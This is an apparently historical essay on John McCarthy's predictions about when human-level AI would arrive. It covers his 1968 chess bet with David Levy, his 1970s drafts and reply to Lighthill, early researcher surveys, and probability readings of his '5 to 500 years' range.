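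Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier he had played Kotok's program at a conference in Edinburgh and beaten it easily. He offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary of £895. McCarthy called over to Michie, who asked for half the bet, and they shook hands on it. Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

Others joined the bet later. Seymour Papert of MIT was even more confident than McCarthy and offered to bet on five years, but Levy told him that would be unfair and held him to ten. Edward Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program, also joined. In about 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that, if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had developed or helped develop.

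| Backer | Stake | Joined | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | £250 | August 1968 | Yes |
| Donald Michie | £250, later £500 | August 1968, raised about 1974 | Yes |
| Seymour Papert | £250 | About 1969 | Yes |
| Edward Kozdrowicki | £250 | 1971 or soon after | No |

Earnest's obituary of McCarthy says instead that McCarthy bet Levy $1,000 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Levy's account is better, because he made the bet and told much the same story in the book chapter *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). The chapter gives the stake as £500, then worth $1,250, split equally between McCarthy and Michie. Levy's (1978) *Spectator* column, written just after the deciding match, confirms the final total of £1,250. Earnest may have been thinking of a later bet, in which Levy staked $1,000 against the computer scientist Dan McCracken. The difference matters because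 Levy was a strong player but far below the world's best, so a forecast that a computer would be world champion by 1978 would have been much bolder.

The parties never wrote the bet down, and Levy does not say in his accounts whether a program had to beat him in a single game or a match. In practice everyone took it to mean a match.

### Toronto, 1978

Levy waited until near the deadline for his main defence of the bet, because for most of the ten years no program was good enough to test him. His opponent was Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin. It ran on a large Control Data computer in Minnesota and sent its moves by telephone to the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, where Levy sat in a soundproof booth in a dinner suit. The match was set for six games in August and September 1978, and Levy needed only a tie to win the bet.

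Chess 4.7 nearly won the first game. Levy underestimated a sacrifice and ended up three pawns down, but the program could not turn its advantage into a win and the game was a draw. In the next two games he used what he called a "do nothing" strategy. He avoided short tactical exchanges, which the program could calculate well, and made quiet moves whose purpose was too many moves ahead for its search to find. Chess 4.7 meanwhile weakened its own position, and Levy won both games.

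Levy then needed only half a point, so he experimented with the sharp tactical chess that suited the program, and lost. He returned to his do-nothing strategy for the fifth game and won it, taking the match 3½ to 1½. He later estimated that Chess 4.7 was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was, enough to make him a clear favourite in any one game.

People kept asking Levy whether he had been paid. He answered in a February 1979 letter, reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly and "with good sportsmanship". Kozdrowicki had not paid and would not settle the matter by letter or telephone, so Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

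McCarthy sent a letter with his cheque. As Levy recalled in 2005, McCarthy said he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him. He was sorry that all the real progress had come from "brute force", meaning programs that examine huge numbers of positions without much understanding of them.

It took computers another 11 years to beat Levy. He won the bet with McCracken in 1984 by easily defeating Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion. At the end of 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, as he had predicted he would. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In his 1978 column Levy had written that the world champion might be a computer program "within a decade or two", and it took 19 years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts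 in 1984 still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

### What the bet says about McCarthy's judgment

The bet is McCarthy's clearest dated forecast. It specified a deadline and an event that anyone could check, and Levy, his opponent, had good reason to hold him to both. The ten-year aim of 1963 comes from other people's recollections, and nobody knows how likely McCarthy thought it was. Most details of the bet come from Levy, who won it, but McCarthy paid, and Levy publicised the bet for years while the losers could have corrected him.

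The bet gives a rough idea of his confidence, since an even-money bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is better than half. However, £250 was much less to a full professor at Stanford than £500 was to Levy, and McCarthy accepted on the spot at a party, so he may not have thought about the odds very carefully.

McCarthy was too optimistic by a factor of about two, since a program took 21 years to beat Levy instead of 10. The mistake must have seemed larger in 1978. He was right that a program would overtake Levy within their lifetimes, and he predicted this when the best programs still lost to Levy easily.

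McCarthy was more seriously wrong about how chess programs would improve. Alexander Kronrod, who headed the Moscow laboratory, had compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study to learn about heredity. Researchers at SAIL took the same view, and hoped that a chess program's weaknesses would point to mental processes they had failed to identify. Brute force made programs stronger without researchers identifying those processes. If Chess 4.7 had won in Toronto, McCarthy would have won the bet with a program he did not consider intelligent. Although his letter could be an excuse for losing, he was paying anyway and had nothing to gain from it.

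For the same reason, the result provides little direct evidence about human-level AI. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole position, and a program can play it without eyes, hands or common sense. A forecaster could be wrong about chess and right about general intelligence, or vice versa. But chess was one of the problems McCarthy was best placed to judge. He had started a program himself and had watched it lose to Moscow the year before the bet. He still underestimated the time required by half, so his dates for less familiar problems, such as wiring a radio, deserve less trust.

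## No date without new ideas, 1973 to 1978

While the chess bet was still running, McCarthy wrote several times that nobody could say when human-level AI would arrive. He thought the field lacked basic ideas and that researchers could not plan the rest of the work until they had them. The best record of this view is a set of drafts from his computer files, which SAILDART preserves from the laboratory's backup tapes. Each file's date is when he saved it, so he may have written parts of the drafts earlier.

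### The memorandum of May 1973

The first draft, McCarthy's *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), is a short memorandum, apparently for a meeting about government support of AI. In it he warned that any policy, ARPA's in particular, would end in disappointment if it ignored the actual state of the science. The file is dated 11 May 1973, five weeks before the tenth anniversary of ARPA's first contract.

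He was sure that people would ultimately be able to make machines capable of any intellectual task that humans can do, and that the machines would work faster, more reliably and with more information. He thought the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. He based his confidence on the general principle that intelligence is a mechanism, and that people can understand any mechanism and implement it on a computer. This argument doesn't help predict a date, because it would be equally good whether the work took ten years or a thousand.

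McCarthy wrote that no one understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme "with a substantial probability of producing high intelligence in a specific time". He compared the difficulty to that of using DNA to produce an artificial animal with specified properties that its offspring would inherit. He added that the two problems were not especially related and that he made the comparison only to help the reader calibrate his estimate.

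The comparison suited the state of biology in 1973. Biologists had known the structure of DNA for twenty years and had worked out the code by which genes specify proteins, but they did not know how genes direct an animal's growth. A biologist could have been certain that an artificial animal was possible without having any idea how to schedule the work.

McCarthy did identify smaller tasks that engineers could plan. He considered vision a mostly separate problem. He thought no one could promise that a programme to match human or even primate vision would succeed, but that vision good enough for useful industrial, military and consumer purposes, such as cars for consumers, was probably "within development range". This was optimistic, since driverless taxis did not carry paying passengers until more than forty years later, though they needed much besides vision.

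McCarthy wrote that progress in the theory of AI had been "disappointingly slow", but no worse than in genetics before the discovery of DNA's structure. He blamed wrong ideas about method. He wanted researchers to separate the epistemological question of what a machine has to know about the world from the heuristic question of how it should search for solutions, and to concentrate on the first, where he thought the missing ideas would be found. He had argued for this since his advice taker paper, but most of the field was looking elsewhere, and he admitted that he had not convinced many others.

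Two years later McCarthy (1975) revised *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, in a file dated 15 April 1975. He changed "high intelligence" to "high general intelligence", which excludes a program that is very good at only one thing. He also added that researchers had implemented some of the mechanisms they understood, and that several more applications were within development range. He left the rest of the passage on timing unchanged, including the artificial animal.

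### The essay of 1974

McCarthy (1974) explained his reasoning more fully in a draft article for general readers, saved in a file dated 7 May 1974. He wrote that neither a full understanding of intelligence nor a program with human-level intelligence was near, and that reaching either would take several steps. He thought nobody could estimate how long this would take, because researchers almost certainly needed some conceptual breakthroughs before they could even say what programs they would have to write.

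McCarthy did not expect faster computers to remove the difficulty, because he thought AI had not reached the point where more speed alone would allow large advances. Once a machine was as intelligent as a person, however, he thought people could make it much smarter just by increasing its speed and memory. In 1978 he was still arguing, against Moravec, that hardware would matter much more after the breakthroughs than before them.

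The essay also gives some idea of what the missing ideas were about. McCarthy listed six kinds of knowledge that a general intelligence needs:

- events happening in time
- how its own actions and those of people affect events
- how to compare situations and decide which it prefers
- material objects, where they are, how they move and what they are made of
- itself as a material object, whose physical state limits what it can do
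- knowledge itself, and how to get it by observing, asking or reading

For the last of these, he imagined a program that needs Christine's telephone number and has enough information to ask Bill, who might have it. The machine would also need many particular facts, such as what happens to an egg dropped on the floor. He called the list a sample and said no one had been able to write down a complete one, "more from confusion than from lack of diligence". Philosophers, he said, had tried for two thousand years without producing anything definite enough to program.

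A manager can estimate how long a team will take to encode a known body of knowledge by timing the first tenth and multiplying by ten. This doesn't work if nobody knows what the whole consists of. McCarthy was as reluctant to discuss how society should use very intelligent machines as he was to predict when they would arrive. He compared such discussion to "concocting a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits".

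### The encyclopedia drafts of 1978

In the spring of 1978 McCarthy wrote an article for *Collier's Encyclopedia*. The first surviving draft, McCarthy (1978), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 2 April. After surveying what programs could do, he concluded that none had a general picture of the world, or of what people do and what happens in it. He wrote that without a breakthrough in this area, human-level intelligence "except in narrow domains is far off".

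McCarthy (1978) dropped the words "far off" in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a revised draft of 9 May. He now reported that some scientists thought computers more intelligent than people were impossible, while others thought they were close to success. He wrote that most would agree that existing methods would lead to further accomplishments, but that human-level intelligence required a breakthrough in giving programs a general view of the world.

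The change may not have been McCarthy's own idea. The revised file contains comments that would not have appeared in print, and in some of them he responds to a version that someone else had evidently edited. In one he objects to the idea that a program is a theory, "because I don't agree with it". In another he explains that he had to make the list of accomplishments "more precise and modest". He doesn't mention the words "far off" in any of them. The editors might well have asked for the change, since an encyclopedia is supposed to report what a field thinks. Both drafts include the need for a breakthrough, but the later one no longer has even a vague statement about time.

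### Does the argument rule out every estimate?

Put together, McCarthy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI requires at least one conceptual breakthrough that nobody has made.
2. Until somebody makes it, nobody can say what programs researchers will have to write.
3. Nobody can estimate how long it will take to write programs that nobody can describe.
4. So nobody can estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

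The argument also requires that breakthroughs not arrive on a predictable schedule, a premise McCarthy did not state in these drafts. If breakthroughs were predictable, a forecaster could add the usual waiting time for one to a guess about how long the programming would take.

With that premise, the argument works well against a schedule, because a schedule adds up the times for known steps and the steps here are unknown. In 1973 McCarthy claimed only this much, denying that anyone could define a programme likely to succeed "in a specific time". In 1974 he made the stronger claim that no estimate was possible at all, but this does not follow. People often make rough estimates for things they do not understand by looking at how long similar things have taken before.

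The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century, is about the crudest method of this kind. If a forecaster knows only that an event has not happened in any of the past *n* years, the chance that it will happen within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Eighteen years passed between the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and the memorandum of 1973, so the chance of human-level AI within *m* years of the memorandum was *m*/(*m* + 19). That is 5% within one year, 50% within 19 years and 95% within 361 years.

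A forecast of somewhere between one year and 361 is too wide for planning a laboratory's work, but it is an estimate, and it uses no information about the remaining steps. It is also about as wide as the range of 5 to 500 years that McCarthy gave later. He might have objected that the formula only measures ignorance and leaves out his knowledge that existing programs were nowhere near general intelligence. That knowledge is a good reason to think 5% is too high a probability for the first year, but it improves the estimate and does not show that estimating is impossible.

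McCarthy's wording also conflicts with the stronger claim. In the 1974 essay he said that the goals were not near, just before saying that nobody could estimate how far off they were. His phrase "far off" in the first encyclopedia draft is a vague estimate too. If a breakthrough can come at any time, it could come next month, and human-level AI might follow quickly. He evidently thought this unlikely, so he must have had a rough sense of how long it would take.

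Chess is a test of the first premise, that further progress requires a breakthrough. In the 1974 essay McCarthy gave the best programs a tournament rating of about 1750, against 2200 for the lowest masters, and said the programs had not improved much in several years. He guessed that the next big improvement would come from a good way of recognising general patterns in a position and searching for moves relevant to them. Three years later a program by Slate and Atkin, an earlier version of the one Levy faced in Toronto, won the Minnesota Open with a master-level performance. It ran on an extremely fast computer and examined hundreds of thousands of positions before each move.

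McCarthy reported the result in both encyclopedia drafts. In the first he added that "champion level play without excessive computation will require new ideas". By writing "without excessive computation", he conceded that a program might reach the same level by computation alone. He had expected chess to need a new idea, but a faster machine had been enough. General intelligence could still be different, because nobody could list everything a person might do on the way to the airport the way a chess program can list every legal move. But the chess result makes his 1974 phrase "almost certainly" look overconfident.

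### The reply to Lighthill

British researchers faced a similar question about support while McCarthy was writing the memorandum. Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university science there, had asked Sir James Lighthill of Cambridge University to assess AI, and it published his report in 1973. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluid motion and was new to AI. McCarthy debated him on television in London that year, alongside Donald Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory, and also wrote a review of the report.

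Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, and category C was the study of the brain and nervous system, including computer models of them. Category B was building robots, which Lighthill also described as a bridge between the other two. He considered category B worthwhile only if it contributed to the others. He defined robots as serving no useful purpose, which excluded factory machines.

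In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, McCarthy objected that this left no place for the field's main scientific work. He thought AI should study the structure of information and of problem solving independently of both applications and brains. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

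The disagreement affects how to judge AI's slow progress. If Lighthill was right, researchers in the middle category had to justify their work by producing useful machines or discoveries about the brain, and after about twenty years they had little of either. McCarthy considered AI a basic science, and people do not usually expect a basic science to deliver its main result by a given year.

McCarthy conceded that AI's practical contributions, though significant, had been mostly peripheral to its central problems. Lisp and time-sharing came out of AI research, but people could have developed them without it. He thought AI had contributed little to the study of the nervous system, mostly by showing that some proposed mechanisms could not do what their inventors claimed, and that it had done more for psychology. He judged AI research "only moderately successful", with a rate of solid progress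 perhaps greater than in most social sciences and less than in many physical sciences.

McCarthy had a better answer to one of Lighthill's examples. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineers had done more than AI researchers to land aircraft automatically. McCarthy replied that those systems had radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. A machine would need AI to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road, and land on it despite cows, potholes and mud. The answer is fair, but no program of the time could do this.

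Lighthill was also disappointed that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy replied that if they could do no better by 1978 he would lose a £250 bet, and would be "disappointed too though not extremely surprised". He had accepted the bet on the spot in 1968, so his confidence had evidently fallen. He thought master-level play probably had to wait for an easy and flexible way of putting general patterns into programs. He did not see how to set a date after which failure to solve this problem would make the whole field a disappointment.

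McCarthy also explained why dated forecasts had failed. Every now and then, he wrote, a researcher invents a general scheme for intelligent behaviour and believes that it needs only the specific knowledge a human has. His examples were Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a simple use of predicate calculus (a standard form of mathematical logic), and PLANNER, a programming language from MIT. With the General Problem Solver and PLANNER, this belief had led researchers to publish forecasts that computers would reach "certain levels of performance in certain time scales". The goals might have been achievable if the inventors had been right about their schemes, but they were wrong. He asked inventors of new schemes to be more guarded about their hopes.

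McCarthy did not say whose work with predicate calculus he meant, but his own advice taker belongs in that group. He did not accuse the group of publishing dates, and as far as anyone knows it published none, since his ten-year aim, if he wrote it down at all, went only to ARPA. Still, he had made much the same mistake when he kept expecting his theory to be ready for the computer, because he believed that he had the right scheme and that mostly details remained.

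His explanation makes the failed forecasts much less damaging to the field, because each refutes only a particular scheme and not the possibility of human-level AI. It also makes his position hard to test, since no amount of failure would count against the programme if every failure means only that another idea is missing. A science council with a limited budget could reasonably want something firmer. McCarthy had given his best response in the memorandum, where he separated the tasks that engineers could plan from those they could not. A sponsor could check the first kind within a few years and judge the second as it judges other basic research.

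### Michie's survey of 1972

Many of McCarthy's colleagues were willing to give a date when asked. In 1972, Michie conducted the earliest known survey about when human-level AI would arrive. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) reports that the survey had 63 respondents, who apparently chose from only five answers. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Nearly three quarters of the respondents chose dates that were still in the future in January 2015.

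Grace compared this with more recent surveys, in which the median was usually thirty to forty years. By that standard the researchers of 1972 were rather cautious, even though they had seen far fewer years of failure. The result is hard to reconcile with the common belief that everyone in early AI expected success within a couple of decades. That belief rests mostly on public statements, and people who make public predictions tend to be more optimistic than their colleagues. A collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

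Respondents had only a few answers to choose from, so the median is less exact than it looks. As Grace points out, a respondent who thought 35 years most likely might have had to choose 50. Respondents also didn't have to give reasons. McCarthy could have objected that 63 people who do not know the remaining steps know no more about the date than one such person, and that 50 years is a natural round number for something a long way off.

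But a survey records how widely opinions differ as well as the middle opinion, and McCarthy's argument does not rule out this kind of estimate. About a quarter of the respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades, and the rest expected it later. A funder could have learned from this that a ten-year programme would probably fail and that a researcher starting a career might live to see success. The funder could not have drawn either conclusion from McCarthy's statement that no one could estimate the time.

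### Einsteins, Maxwells, Faradays and Manhattan Projects

At the end of his 2009 essay on the laboratory's reunion, Markoff reported McCarthy's best-known remark about what AI needed. According to Markoff, McCarthy wrote in 1978 that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". Markoff did not say where McCarthy wrote this, and searches have not found the original. It is not in either of the 1978 encyclopedia drafts.

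BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* gives another version of the remark, with the same year and no source. In it, McCarthy says that to succeed, AI "needs" the same numbers of scientists and "the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects". This version is less tentative than Markoff's, and the words "the funding of" turn the last item into a sum of money. It might be a loose retelling of Markoff's quotation, perhaps by way of a translation. A company website has since copied the BBVA version word for word.

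Such changes happen easily. McCarthy's ARPA proposal had reportedly "envisioned" creating a thinking machine in a decade. A published summary of Markoff's essay turned this into a "pronouncement" that someone could create one in that time.

A similar remark has a clear source. The journalist George Johnson talked to McCarthy at a convention of AI researchers in Austin, Texas, in 1984. In *The State of the Art*, Johnson (1984) reports McCarthy saying that somebody might have a really brilliant idea any day, and that AI might be a problem that "will fall to brilliance so that all we lack is one Einstein". This shows that McCarthy did measure the problem in Einsteins, which makes Markoff's quotation more believable, but it doesn't confirm the numbers or the year.

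McCarthy is not known to have explained his units, but the history of physics suggests what he meant by them.

- Michael Faraday was an experimenter with little mathematics. In 1831 he discovered that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current. A Faraday would be someone who discovers important facts by trying things out.
- James Clerk Maxwell turned the discoveries of Faraday and others into a mathematical theory of electricity and magnetism in the 1860s. A Maxwell would give known facts an exact and unified form.
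- Albert Einstein changed the basic ideas of space, time and energy from 1905. An Einstein would supply a conceptual breakthrough.
- The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, after physicists had discovered that atoms of uranium can split. A Manhattan Project is a very large piece of engineering that starts from known science.

The numbers add up to 8.7 great scientists and less than a third of one engineering project. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, points out that Einstein provided only the initial theoretical basis for the bomb, and that the Manhattan Project then needed more than 100,000 people and a fair amount of further basic science. McCarthy's mixture is unusual in having far more discovery and less construction. It restates the 1974 argument that the main requirement was ideas and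 that programming would be a smaller job to follow.

The numbers are obviously a joke, since there is no such thing as seven tenths of an Einstein and the difference between 1.7 and 1.6 Einsteins means nothing. The decimals imitate the estimates in project proposals, where precise figures can hide the fact that nobody knows how to do the work. Sponsors had been asking McCarthy for such proposals for 15 years. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of his views, though it is surprising that a man who called himself a theorist gave the largest number to the experimenters. Perhaps he thought that AI researchers still had many basic facts to discover.

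The remark is an estimate of what AI would need, and it too contains no date. Only someone who knew when the next Einstein would appear could work one out from it. Physics took 114 years to get from Faraday's discovery to the bomb, but the people who did the work came one after another, and nobody in 1831 could have predicted the intervals between them.

The Manhattan Project is the only unit with a price. It cost about $2 billion at the time, so 0.3 of it comes to $600 million. That would have been about $2.2 billion in 1978 dollars, well over a hundred times what SAIL had received from ARPA in its first ten years, even after allowing for inflation. It would be roughly $11 billion today, since US consumer prices are about 18 times as high as in 1945. Three tenths of the project's staff would be more than 30,000 people, compared with the 128 at SAIL in 1973.

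Adjusting only for inflation understates the effort, because the American economy has grown so much since the war. Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Manhattan Project* puts the project's peak spending at about 0.5% of US national income, equivalent to around $100 billion a year in a recent economy. Three tenths of that is $30 billion, and the largest technology companies each now spend more than this a year on computing equipment, most of it for AI. Such spending would have been out of the question for McCarthy's laboratory, though he expected money to be the smaller part of the requirement.

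I. J. Good, the mathematician who guessed in 1962 that very capable machines would arrive in 1978, also made a serious estimate of their cost. Open Philanthropy (2016), the foundation for which Muehlhauser collected early forecasts, reports it as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. McCarthy's 0.3 Manhattan Projects would be about $1 billion in 1962 dollars, well within that range.

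The agreement is probably accidental, but it is useful to compare how the two men gave their estimates. Good reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, that one with a baby's would cost many times more, and that one with a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. Each step was a guess, but he still gave a number and showed how unsure he was of it, whereas McCarthy gave numbers that nobody could take literally. Good's wide limits on the cost did not keep his date from being wrong.

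### Whether McCarthy was giving up

BBVA OpenMind presents the remark as a resigned admission that McCarthy had to give up his purist idea of AI. In its account, he had reached the end of his research career by 1978. Some facts support this reading. ARPA stopped funding the laboratory at the end of 1979, and McCarthy stopped directing it in 1980.

The article is a poor guide to McCarthy's aims, though. Its writer says his true objective was a computer that passes the Turing test, but McCarthy did not think a machine had to pass it to be intelligent. His research career was not ending in 1978 either, and he kept working on logical AI for decades. Both encyclopedia drafts from that spring give the ultimate goal as understanding intelligence well enough to make computers more intelligent than people.

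Well before the supposed surrender, he had also said that the date was unknown. He told ARPA the same thing in the 1969 proposal, when the laboratory was growing and the ten-year forecast had four years left. If he ever believed in the ten-year date, he probably abandoned it in the 1960s. The documents from the 1970s contain the reasons for having no date, but no doubt that human-level AI is possible.

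McCarthy later complained that others had lowered the goal. In the abstract of his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many "to mistakenly redefine AI". Some of the new definitions left humans to do part of the work that a human-level program should do. In his 2004 slides, he answered "Sure" to the question of whether people would ever reach human-level AI.

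In Austin in 1984 he told Johnson that progress had been "slower than I'd hoped" but perhaps not slower than he had expected, because he had never thought the problems were almost solved. He was remembering his earlier views a little favorably, given how soon he had expected his own theory to be ready. He also compared AI with genetics, as he had in the 1973 memorandum, and thought it conceivable that AI "could take just as long to get to the bottom of". Johnson counted about a century from Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas to the structure of DNA. The comparison gave McCarthy a rough idea of how long the missing ideas might take, though he still did not know what they were.

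## Between 5 and 500 years, the 1980s to 2004

McCarthy compared AI with genetics at the 1984 convention in Austin but did not estimate how long human-level AI would take. The phrase "perhaps decades or a century hence" in the account of his conversation with Johnson is Johnson's own. By 1987 McCarthy was giving a range. His computer files include *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), a list of proposed interview questions with his replies, saved on 15 January. The last question was what he foresaw from AI in the next five to ten years and in the next fifty. He replied that some of the conceptual problems were "not even formulated", and that when people asked how long human-level intelligence would take, "I can only say between 5 and 500 years".

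This is the earliest text found containing the range. McCarthy had probably been using it for some time, since he presented it as his usual answer. He didn't explain the two numbers, which resemble Licklider's "10 or 500" years of 1960. According to an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Minsky once told an audience that people would stop finding intelligence mysterious "in the next ten or a thousand years". Minsky's limits, like McCarthy's, differ by a factor of a hundred.

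### Later uses

*The far out future of AI* (McCarthy, 1987), a draft from September 1987, discusses what people would do with AI once they had it, a subject McCarthy had considered premature in 1974. He placed himself "on the conservative side of predictions" and admitted that always stressing the unsolved problems "gets dull after a while". But he repeated that human-level AI might be five to five hundred years away, because researchers had not yet identified some of the major conceptual problems. Until they did, he wrote, money could not guarantee a solution.

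In the same draft he predicted that AI would stay at human level for only a few weeks. People would pay to run it on faster computers, and it would soon be far more intelligent than they were. He therefore expected machines that could answer scientific questions beyond human ability at roughly the same time as human-level AI.

The next dated use found is in his slides of March 2004. Just before it, McCarthy asked whether there was a "Moore's law" for AI, with performance doubling every two years, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed to believe, and answered "No." Such a trend would have let a forecaster extrapolate a date for human-level AI. He also doubted that faster computers or bigger neural networks would be enough. The wording of the range had changed slightly, to "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Taken literally, this names two possibilities and does not rule out three years or a thousand,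 but nothing suggests that he meant something different from before.

On other occasions he left the range out. McCarthy (2005) gave two answers to *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, a question the website Edge put to scientists. He believed that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is false, and that human-level AI will be achieved, but he gave no date for it. In the November 2007 revision of his article for lay readers, he said only that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. AI had two main lines of research, one imitating people and the other studying common sense facts and the problems the world presents. McCarthy wrote of their progress, "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking."

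McCarthy repeated the range that same year in the abstract of a journal article, *From here to human-level AI* (McCarthy, 2007), where he wrote that a date "cannot be reliably predicted—maybe five years, maybe five hundred years". He added, "I'd be inclined to bet on this 21st century." The abstract of an earlier version opens with the field's slow progress instead, so he seems to have added both remarks when he revised the article for publication. The second remark is the closest he is known to have come to saying which part of the range he thought likely.

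### Narrower dates for smaller things

McCarthy was less cautious about particular applications. In the January 1987 interview text, he expected programs for "heuristic classification" to become economically important in 5 to 10 years. These programs use several sources of information to put a case into one of a fixed set of categories. His example was a system Inference Corporation was building for American Express to decide whether to allow a credit card charge. He also gave 5 to 10 years for industrial robots that could see, but doubted that household servant robots would arrive within 50 years (before 2037).

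This follows the division he had made in his 1973 memorandum between tasks that engineers could plan and those that needed new ideas. The exception on the list is a personal adviser, which he thought would "shortly be feasible". The program would suggest, for instance, how to achieve several goals with one trip. Planning errands takes much the same everyday knowledge of places and people as getting to the airport did in his 1958 paper. In the same answers, he called common sense in computers possible "but not easy", and said the biggest difficulty was getting programs to deal with situations whose concepts nobody had defined in advance. A program that planned a day of errands would have to deal with such situations.

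### From Mendel to the genetic code

McCarthy supported the range in January 1987 with one sentence of history: "It was 100 years from Mendel to the genetic code." Gregor Mendel began his experiments on pea plants in 1856 and published the results in 1866. He found that parents pass on separate hereditary factors, later called genes, in regular proportions. The genetic code matches each group of three chemical letters in a gene to a building block of a protein. Hachette Book Group's *Metzl AI Timeline* (2024) dates the discovery of DNA's double helix to 1953, and the discovery of how messenger RNA carries genetic information out of the cell nucleus to 1961. Biologists deciphered the first three-letter group in 1961 and nearly all of the code by 1966.

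McCarthy's figure of a hundred years is therefore accurate if it runs from Mendel's paper to the full deciphering of the genetic code. Johnson had counted to the discovery of the double helix, 97 years after Mendel's first experiments and 87 after his paper.

The comparison fits McCarthy's argument about missing ideas well. In 1866 nobody could have asked how DNA specifies proteins, because nobody knew that genes were made of DNA. Biologists first had to discover that genes lie on chromosomes, then that DNA carries hereditary information, and then its structure. Each answer made the next question possible. A rich patron in 1870 could not have funded the discovery of the genetic code, or even listed the experiments to pay for. When McCarthy called the problems of AI "not even formulated", he placed the field somewhere in the middle of such a sequence.

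The comparison with genetics also fairly answers an objection McCarthy mentions in the lay article, that AI must be impossible because it had not reached human level by then. After 30 years, genetics had not worked out the genetic code either, and it had hardly any geneticists.

The comparison is a much weaker guide to the length of the wait. It is a single case, and McCarthy picked it knowing how it had turned out. Nuclear physics would have given a figure of four years, from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to a working reactor. Mendel's century also includes a long gap in which almost nobody followed up his work. Three botanists rediscovered his results in 1900, and the genetic code was completed 66 years later. AI research was never neglected in that way. McCarthy himself said in 1987 that there was good work in the United States, Britain and Japan, and that the US Defense Department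 was paying for much of the American work.

The comparison also leaves unclear when AI's hundred years begin. If the Dartmouth summer of 1956 corresponds to Mendel's paper, they end in 2056, 69 years after McCarthy made the comparison. But Mendel had found real laws of inheritance, and if AI had nothing as basic in 1987, the whole century still lay ahead. The end point is doubtful too. Knowing the genetic code let biologists read genes but not build an animal, the task McCarthy had compared with AI in 1973. He could answer that building an AI would be quick once the ideas were there.

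McCarthy took a second historical example from logic. In the undated interview *AI will be simple*, he pointed out that Gottfried Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole invented 150 years later. Boole in turn did not invent predicate calculus, the richer logic that McCarthy's programme relied on. Gottlob Frege published it in 1879.

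McCarthy was struck by how easy these steps look afterwards. If AI took 200 years, he said, the hardest part of the eventual textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. He thought the relevant mental processes were on the surface of people's minds, but that people were not very good at observing them. This explains the two ends of his range better than the example of Mendel does, because someone could have a simple idea next year, or everyone could overlook it for centuries. The lower end also depended on the assumption that no new hardware was needed first. In the lay article, he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier would have been fast enough.

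### What the range implies about probability

McCarthy's range came without probabilities, so to estimate how likely human-level AI was by a given year, a reader has to decide how to spread the probability between 5 and 500 years. The two methods below are interpretations that McCarthy did not endorse.

The simplest assumption is that every year in the range is equally likely. The range covers 495 years, so each year gets about 0.2%, and the median wait is about 252 years. Counting from 1987, the range begins after five years, which leaves 34 years up to 2026. The chance of human-level AI by 2026 is then 34/495, or about 7%.

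The other way is to treat every doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years has the same probability as 10 to 20 or 200 to 400. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that the wait is at most *t* years, for *t* between 5 and 500, is

ln(*t*/5) / ln(100)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 100 is the ratio of the two limits. Each doubling gets about 15%. The median is 50 years, because 50 is ten times the lower limit and a tenth of the upper one. For 39 years, the formula gives ln(7.8)/ln(100), or about 45%.

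| Year of statement | Years covered | Chance by 2026 if every year is equally likely | Chance by 2026 if every doubling is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1992 to 2487 | 7% | 45% |
| 2004 | 2009 to 2504 | 3% | 32% |
| 2007 | 2012 to 2507 | 3% | 29% |

The second interpretation is closer to what McCarthy seems to have meant. If every year were equally likely, there would be only a 1% chance of a wait between 5 and 10 years, and someone who believed that would have little reason to mention five years. The better evidence is that in 2007 he was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century. Human-level AI would have an 18% chance of arriving in the century's remaining 93 years if every year were equally likely, and a 63% chance if every doubling of the wait were. He did not say what odds he wanted, but someone inclined to bet on something usually thinks it more likely than not.

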